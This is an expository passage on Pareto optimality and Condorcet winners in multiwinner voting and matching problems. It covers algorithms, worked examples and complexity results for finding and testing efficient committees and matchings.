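- *Downward lexicographic*: the committee with more members from the voter's top class is better. If the numbers are equal, the next class decides, and so on down.
- *Upward lexicographic*: the committee with fewer members from the bottom class is better. If the numbers are equal, the next class up decides.
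- *Best*: only the favourite member counts.
- *Worst*: only the least liked member counts.

The responsive extension does not rank every pair of committees. A voter who ranks a, b, c, d may prefer {a, d} or {b, c}, depending on how much they value a first choice. If a second voter has the reverse ranking, no committee of two dominates another under the responsive extension. However, {a, d} dominates {b, c} under the downward lexicographic extension, and the reverse holds under the upward one.

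It is tempting to skip these comparisons and elect candidates who are each Pareto optimal on their own. Aziz and colleagues give four rankings that show why this fails:

- voter 1: a, c, b, d
- voter 2: a, d, b, c
- voter 3: b, c, a, d
- voter 4: b, d, a, c

No candidate is above c in all four rankings, and none is above d in all four. But every voter ranks a and b first and third, in some order, and c and d second and fourth, in some order, so {a, b} dominates {c, d} under all five extensions. Schünke (2026) proves in *Pareto Optimality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* that the shortcut does work for approval ballots when the candidates can be ordered so that each voter approves a consecutive group.

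For the responsive extension, the weighted-sum method works with any scores that fall from class to class, such as Borda scores. The group adds up each candidate's scores and elects the top k. If another committee were a responsive improvement, each voter could pair the old members, possibly in a different way from other voters, with new ones whom that voter scores at least as high. No voter's sum would fall and at least one would rise, so the new committee's total would exceed the maximum, which is impossible. In the example, the Borda totals are 8 for a and b and 4 for c and d.

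The two lexicographic extensions need scores that grow faster from class to class. If a member from the jth class from the bottom scores (k + 1)ʲ, one extra member from a class adds more than k members from lower classes could, so the sum ranks committees exactly as the downward extension does. Penalties that grow in the same way towards the bottom give the upward extension.

Repeated improvement is less dependable here. With n voters, m candidates and committees of size k, each responsive improvement lowers the sum of the members' ranks for at least one voter and raises it for none, so there are at most nk(m − k) steps when there are no ties. For the lexicographic extensions, Aziz and colleagues state a limit of m²n, but this is incorrect. With one voter, eight candidates and four seats, there are 70 possible committees, which the voter ranks without ties. Moving up one place at a time from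 the worst to the best takes 69 steps, but m²n is only 64.

### Let the voters choose in turn

In a *serial dictatorship*, the first voter keeps only the outcomes they like best, the second keeps the best of what remains, and so on through all the voters. Any outcome X that survives every round is Pareto optimal. Suppose every voter finds another outcome Y at least as good as X. X was among the first voter's best outcomes, so Y was too, and Y survives the first round. The same reasoning carries Y through every later round. Each voter therefore finds X and Y equally good, so Y does not dominate X.

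The outcomes that survive each step of a serial dictatorship may be too numerous to list. Under overlap utility, weighting the voters avoids the need to list them. If no outcome has more than s parts and there are n voters, voter i gets the weight (s + 1)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. One more shared part for voter i then outweighs everything the later voters could gain together. The weights are large but short to write down (with twenty voters and ten posts, the largest has twenty digits), so a maximum-weight matching algorithm can carry out the serial dictatorship at once.

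For committees and ranked ballots, Aziz and colleagues give an algorithm that describes the surviving committees by the candidates who already have a seat, the number r of open seats, and the set L of candidates who may still fill them. At first L contains everyone and r = k. Each voter in turn goes down their ranking of L, seating whole classes of tied candidates as long as this leaves at least one seat open. The first class they cannot seat this way becomes the new L, and r falls by the number of candidates they seated.

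Take three seats and candidates a to f, with braces for ties:

- voter 1: a, {b, c, d, e}, f
- voter 2: f, b, {c, d}, {a, e}
- voter 3: e, d, {c, f}, {a, b}

Voter 1 seats a. The next class has four candidates for two seats, so L = {b, c, d, e} and r = 2. Voter 2 likes f most, but f is no longer in L, so they seat b, which leaves L = {c, d} and r = 1. Voter 3's favourite, e, is also gone, so they choose d over c. The committee is {a, b, d}.

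The algorithm is *strategyproof*, meaning no voter can get a better committee by submitting a false ranking. When a voter's turn comes, L and r depend only on the earlier ballots. An honest ranking gives the voter their r favorite members of L, and later voters choose only among candidates this voter ranks equally. A false ranking can only replace some of those members with others the voter likes no better.

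Voter 1 chooses first, so if their ranking has no ties, their top k candidates form the committee and nobody else has any influence. Aziz and colleagues consider limiting each voter to k/n seats, rounded up, but a voter can then gain by lying. Suppose two voters are filling two seats, and voter 1 ranks a, b, c while voter 2 ranks a, c, b. If voter 1 is honest, they take a and voter 2 takes c. If voter 1 puts b first, they take b, voter 2 takes a, and voter 1 gets both of their top two candidates. A random order of voters would at least give everyone the same chance of choosing first.

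The algorithm works for the responsive extension and both lexicographic ones. For the worst extension, each voter instead removes their lowest-ranked classes as long as at least k candidates remain. For the best extension, a Pareto optimal committee is easy to find when rankings have no ties, by seating the first voter's favourite, then the second's, and so on until the seats run out. This committee is Pareto optimal because any committee that dominated it would have to contain the same favourites.

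### Where all three methods fail

Ties, one-edge approval, and κ-missing approval with κ ≥ 2 all change the answer for the best extension, and for the same reason.

If some outcome satisfies every voter, it dominates every outcome that doesn't, so every strongly optimal outcome must satisfy every voter. If we could find a strongly optimal outcome quickly, we could therefore decide quickly whether everyone can be satisfied, by checking whether any voter disapproves of it. That decision problem is NP-complete in these models, so finding a strongly optimal outcome is NP-hard, as Boehmer and Dierking prove for matchings and Aziz and colleagues prove for committees that voters judge by their best member. The same argument applies to committees and spanning trees under 1-missing approval, where deciding whether everyone can be satisfied is also NP-complete.

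The same difficulty arises in all three methods. The unweighted sum is the number of approvals, which is hard to maximise, and an improvement is hard to find. In a serial dictatorship, each satisfied voter adds a condition such as "at least one of these three edges", and deciding whether one more condition is compatible with the earlier ones is again the satisfiability problem.

For committees with ranked ballots, the results are as follows.

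| Extension | Producing a Pareto optimal committee | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive | linear time | decreasing scores, or voters in turn |
| Downward lexicographic | linear time | voters in turn |
| Upward lexicographic | linear time | voters in turn |
| Worst | linear time | voters in turn strike out their lowest classes |
| Best | polynomial without ties, NP-hard with ties | voters in turn seat their favourites |

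### Optimality together with representation

Pareto optimality permits a dictatorship, so a group may also want a fairness condition. A mild one for approval ballots is *justified representation*. With n voters and k seats, it requires that if n/k or more voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters approves an elected member.

Proportional approval voting satisfies both conditions. It gives a committee 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j points for a voter who approves j members, and elects the committee with the most points. The score rises whenever some voter gains and no voter loses, so the weighted-sum proof also applies here. But because each additional approved member adds fewer points, the number of points a candidate adds depends on who else is elected, and finding the winning committee is NP-hard.

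Dong (2026) proves that no polynomial-time rule can guarantee both justified representation and Pareto optimality unless P = NP. (ChatGPT found the first proof, and Dong verified and rewrote it.) The proof builds elections in which each candidate is approved by three ordinary voters, and one extra voter approves only the candidates that encode a hard covering problem. Justified representation ensures that the ordinary voters approve almost equal numbers of committee members. If the covering problem has a solution, any committee that satisfies justified representation can therefore be replaced by one in which the extra voter approves all but at most six members and every other voter approves as many as before. If the original committee is also Pareto optimal, the extra voter must already approve all but at most six of its members, so counting the members that voter approves shows whether the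 covering problem has a solution.

Weak optimality is more useful here than the one-voter trick suggests. *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees* (Peters, Vaish and Yadav, 2026) studies a local version of proportional approval voting, which swaps one member at a time until no swap raises the score by more than a small threshold. The resulting committees are weakly optimal, even though the search considers only single swaps. The paper's own polynomial-time algorithm starts the swaps from a good rounded solution. Its committee is weakly optimal, satisfies a stronger form of justified representation, and has at least 0.79 of the best possible score. No fractional committee can give every voter more than about 1.35 times as much utility.

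### Which rules for ranked ballots are Pareto efficient?

Most voting rules in use were not designed with dominance between committees in mind. In *Pareto-efficiency of ordinal multiwinner voting rules*, Lainé, Lang and colleagues (2025) check whether the well-known ones are Pareto-efficient when voters' rankings have no ties, and the results vary widely.

The single transferable vote always elects a Pareto optimal committee under the downward lexicographic extension. It seats a candidate who reaches a quota of first places, eliminates the weakest candidate when nobody reaches it, and transfers votes to the voters' next choices. The first candidate to win a seat is some voter's favourite, so any committee that this voter likes at least as much as the elected one must include that candidate. The next winner is some voter's favourite among the rest, so the same argument applies. Repeating it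 for every seat shows that any committee all voters like at least as much as the elected one must be identical to it.

The result depends on voters caring most about their top choice. Suppose two voters rank the candidates a, x, y, b and b, x, y, a, and there are two seats. The rule elects {a, b}. If both voters value their first to fourth choices at 10, 9, 8 and 0, then {x, y} is worth 17 to each of them and {a, b} only 10.

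By contrast, the k-Borda rule, which elects the k candidates with the highest Borda totals, always gives a Pareto optimal outcome under the responsive extension, but not always under the lexicographic one. For example, with k = 2 and the rankings a, b, c, d, f, e and e, b, c, d, f, a, it elects {b, c}, but lexicographic voters would both prefer {a, e} because it contains each voter's favourite.

Some rules fail even the responsive test. One compares each member of a committee with each non-member, counts the voters who prefer the member, and takes the smallest count as the committee's score. Lainé and colleagues construct an election with twenty voters, two seats, candidates b and d, and two groups of five near-identical candidates. Inside each group the majorities form a cycle, so each candidate loses to a groupmate by 16 votes to 4. Any committee with a candidate from either group therefore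 scores at most 4. The committee {b, d} scores 5 and wins, though all twenty voters would prefer a committee with one candidate from each group. This happens because the rule compares members one by one; a Condorcet winner among whole committees could never be dominated in this way.

A Pareto optimal outcome can still be one that nearly all voters like less than some other outcome. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) gives a family of one-seat elections in which the single transferable vote elects such a candidate. For example, suppose there are five candidates and 17 voters. Candidate x has 2 first places, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and y₄ have 1, 2, 4 and 8. Everyone who ranks y₂, y₃ or y₄ first ranks y₁ second and x third, and y₁'s one supporter ranks x second. The rule eliminates y₁, then y₂, then y₃, and all their votes end up with x, who beats y₄ by 9 to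 8. Yet 15 of the 17 voters prefer y₁ to x. The same paper proves that certain rules derived from serial vetoes, in which voters take turns striking out candidates, limit how many voters can prefer another candidate to the winner. In a one-seat election with five candidates, at most four fifths of the voters can prefer any one rival to the winner under these rules.

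## How hard is it to check that an outcome is Pareto optimal?

A group often starts with a proposed outcome, such as keeping the current committee or adopting a manager's draft assignment of interns. It then needs to know whether another outcome would help somebody and hurt nobody. Under overlap utility, checking that no such outcome exists is coNP-complete for both committees and matchings, although the previous section's methods produce a strongly optimal outcome in polynomial time.

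Checking whether a given committee is Pareto optimal can be harder than finding one that is. A group that is free to choose can pick a committee whose optimality is easy to prove, such as the k candidates with the most approvals. But a given committee may not maximise any weighted sum of utilities, and testing it may then require ruling out every rival. With 100 candidates and ten seats, there are about 17 trillion rivals.

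Schünke restates the condition in terms of exchanges. A committee is strongly optimal exactly when no set of outsiders dominates an equally large set of its members. The number of possible exchanges still grows exponentially with k. Checking only one-member exchanges is not enough, except on some restricted kinds of ballots, and the proof that testing is hard shows why.

### A committee of dummies

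Boehmer and Dierking reduce Vertex Cover to testing weak Pareto optimality. As in the earlier reduction from this problem, the voters are the edges of a graph, and each approves its two endpoints. The candidates are the vertices and k dummies, d₁ to dₖ, whom nobody approves. The committee to test, D, consists of all the dummies.

D gives every voter a utility of 0, so another outcome is strictly better for everyone exactly when it contains an endpoint of every edge, meaning its vertices form a vertex cover of size at most k. D is therefore weakly Pareto optimal exactly when no such cover exists, so a fast test for weak Pareto optimality would also solve Vertex Cover quickly.

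For a triangle with vertices x, y and z and one seat, D is {d₁}. The committee {x} gives the voters xy and xz an approved member but gives yz none. Likewise, {y} and {z} each leave one voter without an approved member. No committee helps all three voters, so D is weakly optimal. With two seats, {x, y} gives xy two approved members and the other two voters one each. All three voters gain, so D is not weakly optimal.

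This D can't be used to test strong optimality, because {x} helps two voters and hurts nobody whether or not a cover exists. Aziz and colleagues fix this by creating k voters for each edge uv. The i-th of them approves u, v and dᵢ, so each edge voter has exactly one approved member in D and could lose it. One extra voter approves the endpoints of one edge and no dummy, and so has no approved member in D.

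Suppose a committee W dominates D. W must leave out at least one dummy, say dᵢ. The i-th voter of each edge loses that dummy, so W must contain an endpoint of every edge to make up for it. The vertices in W therefore form a vertex cover. Conversely, any k vertices that include a vertex cover dominate D, because they give each edge voter at least one approved member and also give one to the extra voter, who had none in D. So D is strongly optimal exactly when the graph has no vertex cover of size k.

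For the triangle with one seat, there are three edge voters and the extra voter, who here approves x and y:

| Committee | Voter {x, y, d₁} | Voter {y, z, d₁} | Voter {x, z, d₁} | Extra voter {x, y} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {d₁} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {x} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {y} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {z} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With one seat, replacing d₁ with any rival leaves an edge voter with no approved member, so {d₁} is strongly optimal. With two seats there are six edge voters, and {x, y} dominates {d₁, d₂}. But replacing only d₁ with x leaves the voter who approves y, z and d₁ with no approved member, and every other single exchange harms some voter in the same way. A group that checked only single exchanges would therefore wrongly conclude that {d₁, d₂} is optimal.

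### Two approvals or three

No voter in this proof approves more than three candidates. Aziz and colleagues show that three is the smallest such limit at which testing strong optimality under overlap utility is hard, because a polynomial-time test exists when each voter approves at most two.

To test D, we work out what a rival must contain to leave no voter worse off. If all of a voter's approved candidates are in D, the rival must keep them all, and we call these members *fixed*. If a voter approves one member p who is not fixed and one outsider q, the rival must contain at least one of p and q, which we draw as an edge between them. Every other voter approves either no member of D or one who is fixed, and so adds no further requirement. A rival therefore leaves no voter worse off exactly when it contains the fixed members and a vertex cover of the graph of these edges.

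Vertex Cover is hard in general, but this graph is *bipartite*, meaning that its vertices fall into two groups (here, members and outsiders) and every edge joins one group to the other. By König's theorem, the smallest vertex cover in a bipartite graph has exactly as many vertices as the largest matching has edges. A cover is never smaller than a matching, since it needs a separate vertex for each matching edge. In other graphs the smallest cover can be larger than the largest matching, as in a triangle, where the largest matching has one edge and the smallest cover has two vertices. We can find a largest matching in polynomial time, which also gives us the size of the smallest cover here.

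The non-fixed members of D already cover every edge. If a smaller cover exists, using it frees at least one seat, which the group can give to a candidate whom some voter approves but does not yet have. If no voter lacks an approved candidate, D is optimal anyway. If no smaller cover exists, a rival built from another cover of the same size can still dominate D, provided that this cover helps some voter, which happens if it contains both ends of an edge or a candidate approved by a voter who had no edge.

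To check whether some smallest cover contains a vertex q, the test attaches a new vertex to q and computes the size of the smallest cover again. If the size stays the same, such a cover exists. To check whether some smallest cover contains both ends of an edge, the test attaches a new vertex to each end and compares the sizes in the same way.

Aziz and colleagues give an example with two seats, the committee {a, b} and five ballots: {a, c}, {b, c}, {b, d}, {d, e} and {e, f}. The first three voters produce the edges a–c, c–b and b–d. The largest matching consists of a–c and b–d, so every cover needs at least two vertices and uses both seats. If we attach a new vertex to d, the largest matching still has two edges, so some smallest cover contains d, namely {c, d}. Electing c and d leaves each of the first three voters with one approved member and gives one to the fourth, who had none. Therefore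 {a, b} is not strongly optimal.

The method fails when voters can approve a third candidate, because a voter who loses a committee member may then accept either of two outsiders. The edges between outsiders can form any graph, including one with triangles, so König's theorem no longer applies.

Testing weak optimality is already coNP-complete when each voter approves only two candidates, as in the first reduction, so it becomes hard with fewer approvals per voter than testing strong optimality. A rival outcome that refutes strong optimality only has to avoid harming voters who already have an approved candidate, but one that refutes weak optimality must also give an approved candidate to every voter who has none. These added requirements can again link any two candidates outside the outcome being tested.

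### Small committees, best members and worst members

If there are only a few seats, a computer can try every committee. With 100 candidates and three seats, there are 161,700 committees. For k seats, the number grows roughly as the k-th power of the number of candidates. Ideally, a larger k would multiply the running time by some factor but leave the power fixed. Vertex Cover has an algorithm like this. It takes an uncovered edge, tries each of its two endpoints, and repeats this at most k times, which gives at most 2ᵏ branches.

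Aziz and colleagues prove that testing strong optimality is W[2]-hard when the parameter is the committee size, which is strong evidence that no fixed-parameter algorithm exists for that parameter. Their proof uses Hitting Set instead of Vertex Cover. In Hitting Set, the task is to choose k elements so that each set in a given list contains at least one of them. The sets can be any size, so the number of branches is not bounded by any function of k alone. The ballots in the resulting election can be equally long.

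The difficulty also depends on how voters judge a committee. If each voter judges it only by its worst member, the test takes polynomial time. A rival committee leaves a voter no worse off exactly when it avoids every candidate that voter ranks below their current worst member, so the test first removes all such candidates for every voter. Then, for each voter separately, it also removes the candidates that voter ranks level with their current worst member. If at least k candidates remain for some voter, any k of them form a Pareto improvement. Otherwise, the committee is optimal.

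For example, suppose one voter ranks a, b, c, d, another ranks d, c, b, a, and the committee is {b, c}. The first voter's worst member is c, which rules out d. The second voter's worst member is b, which rules out a. Making the first voter better off would also require dropping c, leaving only b for two seats. Making the second voter better off would require dropping b, leaving only c. So {b, c} is Pareto optimal.

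Testing Pareto optimality is coNP-complete when only the best member counts, even if each voter approves just two candidates. A voter with two approved members then needs to keep only one of them, rather than both as under overlap utility. The graph's edges can therefore connect any two members, and the graph need not be bipartite.

Aziz and colleagues use this to solve Vertex Cover by repeated improvement. For a graph with q vertices, they set up an election with q seats. The candidates are the vertices and q − k dummies, and each dummy has one voter who approves only that dummy. The process starts from the committee of all vertices, which satisfies every edge voter. Each improvement seats another dummy, while the remaining vertices must still cover the graph. The process seats all the dummies exactly when k vertices can cover the graph.

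With k = 2, the triangle needs one dummy, and the committee {x, y, d₁} satisfies every voter. With k = 1, it needs two dummies, and the process stops at {x, y, d₁} because a committee with both dummies has only one seat left, and one vertex can't cover all three edges.

### From committees to matchings

A matching does not have a fixed number of seats, so the hardness proof for committees does not carry over directly. Boehmer and Dierking reproduce the seat limit by adding two voters. For each candidate a, their graph has two edges, "a in" and "a out", that share an endpoint and touch no other edges, so a matching can contain at most one of them. Each original voter wants the "in" edges of the candidates they approve. One of the added voters wants all the "in" edges, and the other wants all the "out" edges.

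The matching to test contains "a in" for each member a of the committee D and "a out" for every other candidate a. With m candidates, it gives the two control voters overlaps of k and m − k. A matching can use at most one edge from each candidate's pair, and that edge counts for only one control voter, so the two overlaps never add up to more than m. A rival matching that lowers neither overlap must therefore contain exactly k "in" edges and m − k "out" edges. Such a rival corresponds to a committee of size k and gives every original voter the same overlap as that committee does in the election. So some matching dominates the tested one exactly when some committee of size k dominates D.

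To disprove weak optimality, a rival matching must also make the control voters better off, which is impossible if the total is fixed at m. Boehmer and Dierking therefore add a separate edge e\* that both control voters want and the tested matching omits. A rival that contains e\* can give each of them one more edge than before, but only if it still has exactly k "in" edges.

In the triangle with one seat, the candidates are x, y, z and d₁, and the tested matching leaves out the three vertices. It gives the "out" voter three edges and the "in" voter one. A rival matching with x and y in would satisfy all three edge voters, but the "out" voter would still get only three edges ("z out", "d₁ out" and e\*). With two seats, there are five candidates, and the tested matching gives the "in" voter two edges and the "out" voter three. The rival with x and y in gives the "in" voter three edges and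 the "out" voter four, counting e\*, so every voter gains.

Each pair of edges amounts to a yes-no issue, so the same argument shows that testing whether a slate is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete if voters may leave issues blank. The argument also works for spanning trees if two different cables can join the same two houses. When the houses stand in a row and two cables join each pair of neighbours, a spanning tree contains exactly one of the two cables between each pair.

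A matching is not strongly optimal if it has room for another edge that some voter wants, and this is easy to check. But the check only rules out matchings that are not maximal. Boehmer and Dierking prove that deciding whether a matching is strongly optimal remains coNP-complete when every ballot and every outcome must be maximal.

### Testing when voters approve or disapprove

Under κ-missing approval with κ at most 1, the search for improvements that Boehmer and Dierking use to construct a strongly optimal matching can also test a given matching M, if it starts from M instead of the empty matching. For each voter who disapproves of M, it checks whether some matching satisfies that voter and everyone who approves M. Any such matching dominates M, and if there is none, M is strongly optimal. With twenty board members, this takes at most twenty checks.

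Checking weak optimality takes even less work. If any voter approves M, that voter cannot gain, so M is weakly optimal. If nobody approves M, a single check is enough, because M is then weakly optimal exactly when no matching satisfies everyone.

In the path example, {b} passes the strong test for κ = 0 because no matching satisfies both groups of board members, but it fails for κ = 1 because {a} satisfies all five members.

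For κ ≥ 2, and also under one-edge approval, both tests are coNP-complete. For weak optimality, the proof uses an election where each ballot has κ + 1 edges, so no voter approves the empty matching. The empty matching is then weakly optimal unless some matching satisfies every voter, and deciding whether such a matching exists is NP-complete.

For strong optimality, the proof needs a matching that all voters but one approve and that has no obvious improvement. The empty matching does not work, because satisfying a single voter already improves on it. Boehmer and Dierking build a suitable matching from a formula whose clauses have κ + 1 literals. Each variable becomes a ring of six edges, numbered 1 to 6, in which edge 1 stands for "true" and edge 4 for "false". The tested matching can contain both edges because they lie opposite each other. It does so for every variable, making each one true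 and false at once, and therefore satisfies every clause voter.

The one dissatisfied voter can be satisfied only by an edge that displaces another, and two voters for each variable depend on the displaced edge. For each variable, one of these voters can then be satisfied only by edge 2 or 5 of the ring, and the other only by edge 3 or 6. A matching can satisfy both with edges 2 and 6, which rule out edge 1, or with edges 3 and 5, which rule out edge 4. Either choice leaves the variable with at most one value. The clause voters still approve only if these values satisfy the formula, so the tested matching has an improvement exactly when the formula has a solution.

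Weak optimality demands less of an outcome, but it can be easier or harder to test:

| Setting | Testing weak optimality | Testing strong optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Committees, overlap utility, at most two approvals per voter | coNP-complete | polynomial |
| Committees, overlap utility, up to three approvals | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Matchings, overlap utility | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
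| Matchings, one-edge approval | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| The same, with maximal matchings only | always passes | coNP-complete |
| Matchings, κ-missing approval, κ ≤ 1 | polynomial | polynomial |
| Matchings, κ-missing approval, κ ≥ 2 | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

In the fifth row, every outcome is weakly optimal if each edge of the graph is on some voter's ballot. Any maximal matching then contains an edge that some voter wants, so that voter already approves the outcome and cannot gain from another.

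### Compromises that no weights select

Under overlap utility, an outcome that maximises a positively weighted sum of utilities is easy to certify as Pareto optimal, since the weights serve as a proof. The hard cases are among the Pareto optimal outcomes that maximise no such sum.

Suppose two voters have utilities (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3) for three outcomes. No outcome dominates another, so all three are Pareto optimal. With weights λ₁ and λ₂, their weighted sums are 3λ₁, λ₁ + λ₂ and 3λ₂. The larger weight is at least the average of the two, so the larger of 3λ₁ and 3λ₂ is at least 1.5 · (λ₁ + λ₂). One of the extreme outcomes therefore always has a larger weighted sum than the middle one. Becker and colleagues give these numbers for a one-seat election in which voters assign values to candidates.

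The same thing can happen with matchings. Let applicant 1 be eligible for posts A and B, applicant 2 for B and C, and applicant 3 for C and A. The six possible edges form a ring, and only two matchings fill all three posts. One board member wants 1 in A, 2 in B and 3 in C, while another wants 1 in B, 2 in C and 3 in A. These two matchings give utilities of (3, 0) and (0, 3). Any matching with an edge from each ballot has exactly two edges and gives (1, 1). For example, placing 1 in A and 2 in C leaves applicant 3 without a post and post B empty, yet this matching is strongly Pareto optimal.

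A coin toss between the two full assignments would give each board member 1.5 edges on average, which is better for both than getting 1 for certain. The previous section's result about fractional committees can be read the same way, because a candidate's share of a seat can be treated as the probability that a lottery elects them. An outcome maximises some positively weighted sum of the voters' utilities exactly when no lottery over outcomes dominates it in expected utility.

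Testing an outcome against all lotteries is much easier than testing it against all outcomes, at least under overlap utility. Written out directly, a lottery needs a probability for every outcome, which may mean millions of numbers. But let xₑ be the probability that part e belongs to the chosen outcome. The expected overlap of voter v is then

the sum of xₑ over all e in B(v),

because each part on the ballot adds 1 with probability xₑ. The voters' expected utilities depend only on these numbers, and there is just one for each part.

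The numbers must meet certain conditions to correspond to a lottery. For a committee, each number must lie between 0 and 1, and they must add up to k. For matchings of applicants to posts, no number may be negative, and the numbers on the edges at each applicant or post must add up to at most 1. Any numbers that meet these conditions come from some lottery over committees or matchings. Matchings in general graphs and spanning trees require exponentially many further conditions, but an algorithm can quickly find one that a given set of numbers violates, if there is one, which is enough for polynomial time.

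To test outcome X, let s(v) be the gain of voter v, and solve this problem:

- maximise the sum of s(v) over all voters;
- for every voter v, the sum of xₑ over e in B(v) must equal |B(v) ∩ X| + s(v), with s(v) ≥ 0;
- the numbers xₑ must meet the conditions for a lottery.

The objective and all the conditions are linear, so this is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. If the maximum is 0, no lottery dominates X. No single outcome dominates X either, since a single outcome is a lottery with one possible result, so X is strongly Pareto optimal. To check weak Pareto optimality, the program instead maximises one gain that all voters share. Becker and colleagues also give a program that finds the weights for a committee that passes, which anyone can check by adding up each candidate's weighted approvals.

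In the ring of applicants and posts, setting all six numbers to ½ gives each board member a gain of ½. The matching with 1 in A and 2 in C therefore fails the lottery test even though it is Pareto optimal, so failing the test does not prove that an outcome isn't Pareto optimal. Requiring each xₑ to be 0 or 1 makes the program an exact test of Pareto optimality, but solving programs with whole-number variables is NP-hard in general.

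The two tests can give different answers on Vertex Cover instances. Suppose there are four vertices, all joined to each other, and two seats. Covering all six edges requires three vertices, so the committee of two dummies in the construction by Aziz and colleagues is strongly optimal. But giving each vertex half a seat keeps every edge voter's utility at 1 and raises the extra voter's from 0 to 1. The committee fails the lottery test because a half-elected vertex can cover half of an edge.

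The shortcut does not extend to approval utilities in the same way. For example, a voter may approve any outcome that contains a or c. If a lottery includes each with probability ½, the voter approves the outcome with probability 1 when the lottery always picks exactly one of them, but with probability ½ when it always picks both or neither. Both lotteries have the same values xₑ, so these values alone do not determine the voter's expected utility.

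One could respond by requiring outcomes to pass the lottery test. Becker and colleagues argue for this by showing how little plain Pareto optimality can guarantee. In their construction, two seats are to be filled from c₁, c₂ and, say, twenty other candidates. For each pair of the twenty, there are two voters who approve the other eighteen. One of these voters also approves c₁ and the other c₂. The committee {c₁, c₂} gives each of the 380 voters exactly one approved member, and it is Pareto optimal because any other committee leaves some voter with none. Yet replacing it with two of the twenty would give 306 voters a second approved member, leave 72 with one, and leave only 2 with none. A lottery that gives each of the twenty a one-in-ten chance of a seat would give every voter 1.8 approved members on average.

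The stricter standard can conflict with fairness. Proportional approval voting can elect a committee that is worse for every voter than some lottery. Dong reports that Jin, Liu and Tao have proved that in some elections, no committee both satisfies justified representation and passes the weak form of the lottery test. A group that wants to guarantee both fairness and a fast check of efficiency therefore cannot simply replace Pareto optimality with the stricter standard.

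## Is there always a Condorcet winner when voters only approve or disapprove?

A Pareto optimal outcome can lose a majority vote badly. In the earlier example with twenty posts, the strongly Pareto optimal matching that satisfies one demanding board member loses 20 to 1 against the matching that satisfies the other twenty. A weak Condorcet winner never loses a majority vote, but one may not exist under general preferences, whereas one always exists under approval utilities.

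### Approval counts decide every vote

Let A(X) be the set of voters who approve outcome X. A voter strictly prefers X to Y only if they approve X and disapprove Y, so X beats Y when

|A(X) ∖ A(Y)| > |A(Y) ∖ A(X)|.

Voters who approve both outcomes are on neither side. Adding their number to both sides leaves the inequality true and turns it into |A(X)| > |A(Y)|. A majority vote between two outcomes therefore always goes to the one with more approvals, and it is a tie if the numbers are equal. This gives a lemma that Boehmer and Dierking describe as folklore:

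- X is a weak Condorcet winner exactly when no outcome has more approvals than X.
- X is a strong Condorcet winner exactly when every other outcome has fewer approvals than X.

Majority cycles cannot occur, because each outcome in a cycle would need more approvals than the next, and the last would need more than the first. The argument works only with two levels of utility, since Condorcet's cycle of three voters and three options is possible with three levels.

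A weak Condorcet winner may have very little support. Suppose 100 board members are filling a single post, each approves of only one applicant, and no two approve of the same one. Every appointment has one approval, so it ties with the other 99 appointments and beats leaving the post empty. All 100 appointments are weak Condorcet winners, although 99 members disapprove of each.

### Certain to exist, hard to find

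Since there are finitely many outcomes, at least one has the most approvals. A weak Condorcet winner therefore always exists, whether the group chooses a committee, a slate, a spanning tree or a matching, so an algorithm that only has to decide whether one exists can return "yes" without reading the ballots.

Finding a Condorcet winner is NP-hard for matchings under one-edge approval and under κ-missing approval for every κ. Counting the winner's approvals gives the maximum number of approvals any matching can get, and that number is NP-hard to compute in these cases.

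When κ is 0 or 1, the problem is easy if some matching satisfies everyone. The weak winners are then exactly the matchings that everyone approves, and the union check or the 2-SAT formula finds one. To test whether it is the only one, the group takes each edge of the graph in turn, reverses the decision to include or omit it, and uses the same tools to check whether any matching with that change satisfies everyone. If none does for any edge, the winner is strong. The hard cases are those in which no matching satisfies everyone.

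### Testing a proposed winner

By the lemma, a matching is a weak Condorcet winner unless another matching has more approvals. Boehmer and Dierking prove that testing whether a given matching is one is coNP-complete for one-edge approval and for every κ, and that the same is true for strong winners.

For κ = 0 and κ = 1, testing Pareto optimality is easy because an improvement must keep all of M's supporters and gain at least one more. If 20 of 40 voters approve M, that leaves only 20 groups to check. A rival that beats M in a majority vote may lose some of M's supporters if it gains more voters elsewhere, so the approval of any 21 of the 40 voters is enough, and there are about 131 billion such groups.

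To prove that the test is hard, Boehmer and Dierking add a new matching with its own loyal voters. They start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some matching in a graph G has at least k approvals. For κ = 0, the construction has two steps:

1. Attach a new edge to every vertex of G, leading to a new vertex that has no other edges. Let M be the set of all these new edges.
2. Add k − 1 loyal voters, each of whom wants all of M.

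M uses every vertex of G, so no edge of G can be added to it. Any other matching lacks at least one new edge, so no loyal voter approves it and only the original voters can. If each original voter lists at least one edge, none of them approves M. M therefore has only the approvals of the k − 1 loyal voters, and it loses a majority vote exactly when some matching in G has at least k approvals. With k loyal voters instead of k − 1, a matching in G with k approvals ties with M, so the same construction shows that testing for a strong winner is hard.

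In the earlier ring of five board members, no matching satisfies more than two of them. The construction gives each post a stand-in applicant and each applicant a stand-in post. The matching M uses only these stand-ins, so it fills none of the firm's posts with a real applicant. M is still a weak Condorcet winner when there are two loyal voters, but it loses by two votes to one when there is only one.

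If κ = 1, a loyal voter can do without one new edge, which could leave room for an edge of G. The proof prevents this by using up that allowance elsewhere. It adds a star with edges s₁ to s₄ and two separate pairs of adjacent edges, {p₁, p₂} and {q₁, q₂}. A matching can contain at most one edge from the star and one from each pair. The proof also adds four groups of control voters, each with one more member than the original electorate.

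| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| Group 1 | s₁, p₁ |
| Group 2 | s₂, p₂ |
| Group 3 | s₁, p₂, q₁ |
| Group 4 | s₃, q₂ |
| Loyal voters | all new edges attached to G, and s₄ |

The matching to test is M together with s₁, p₂ and q₂. The loyal voters and all four groups approve it. A rival can gain only the original voters, so it cannot beat the tested matching if it loses a whole group. To keep groups 1 and 2, it must take an edge for one of them from the star and an edge for the other from the p pair. That excludes s₃ and s₄. Group 4 then needs q₂, which excludes q₁, so group 3 needs both s₁ and p₂. Every rival that keeps all four groups therefore contains s₁, p₂ and q₂. Each loyal voter is already missing s₄, so they approve such a rival only if it contains every new edge, just as with κ = 0. For larger κ, the proof uses κ stars and 2κ pairs.

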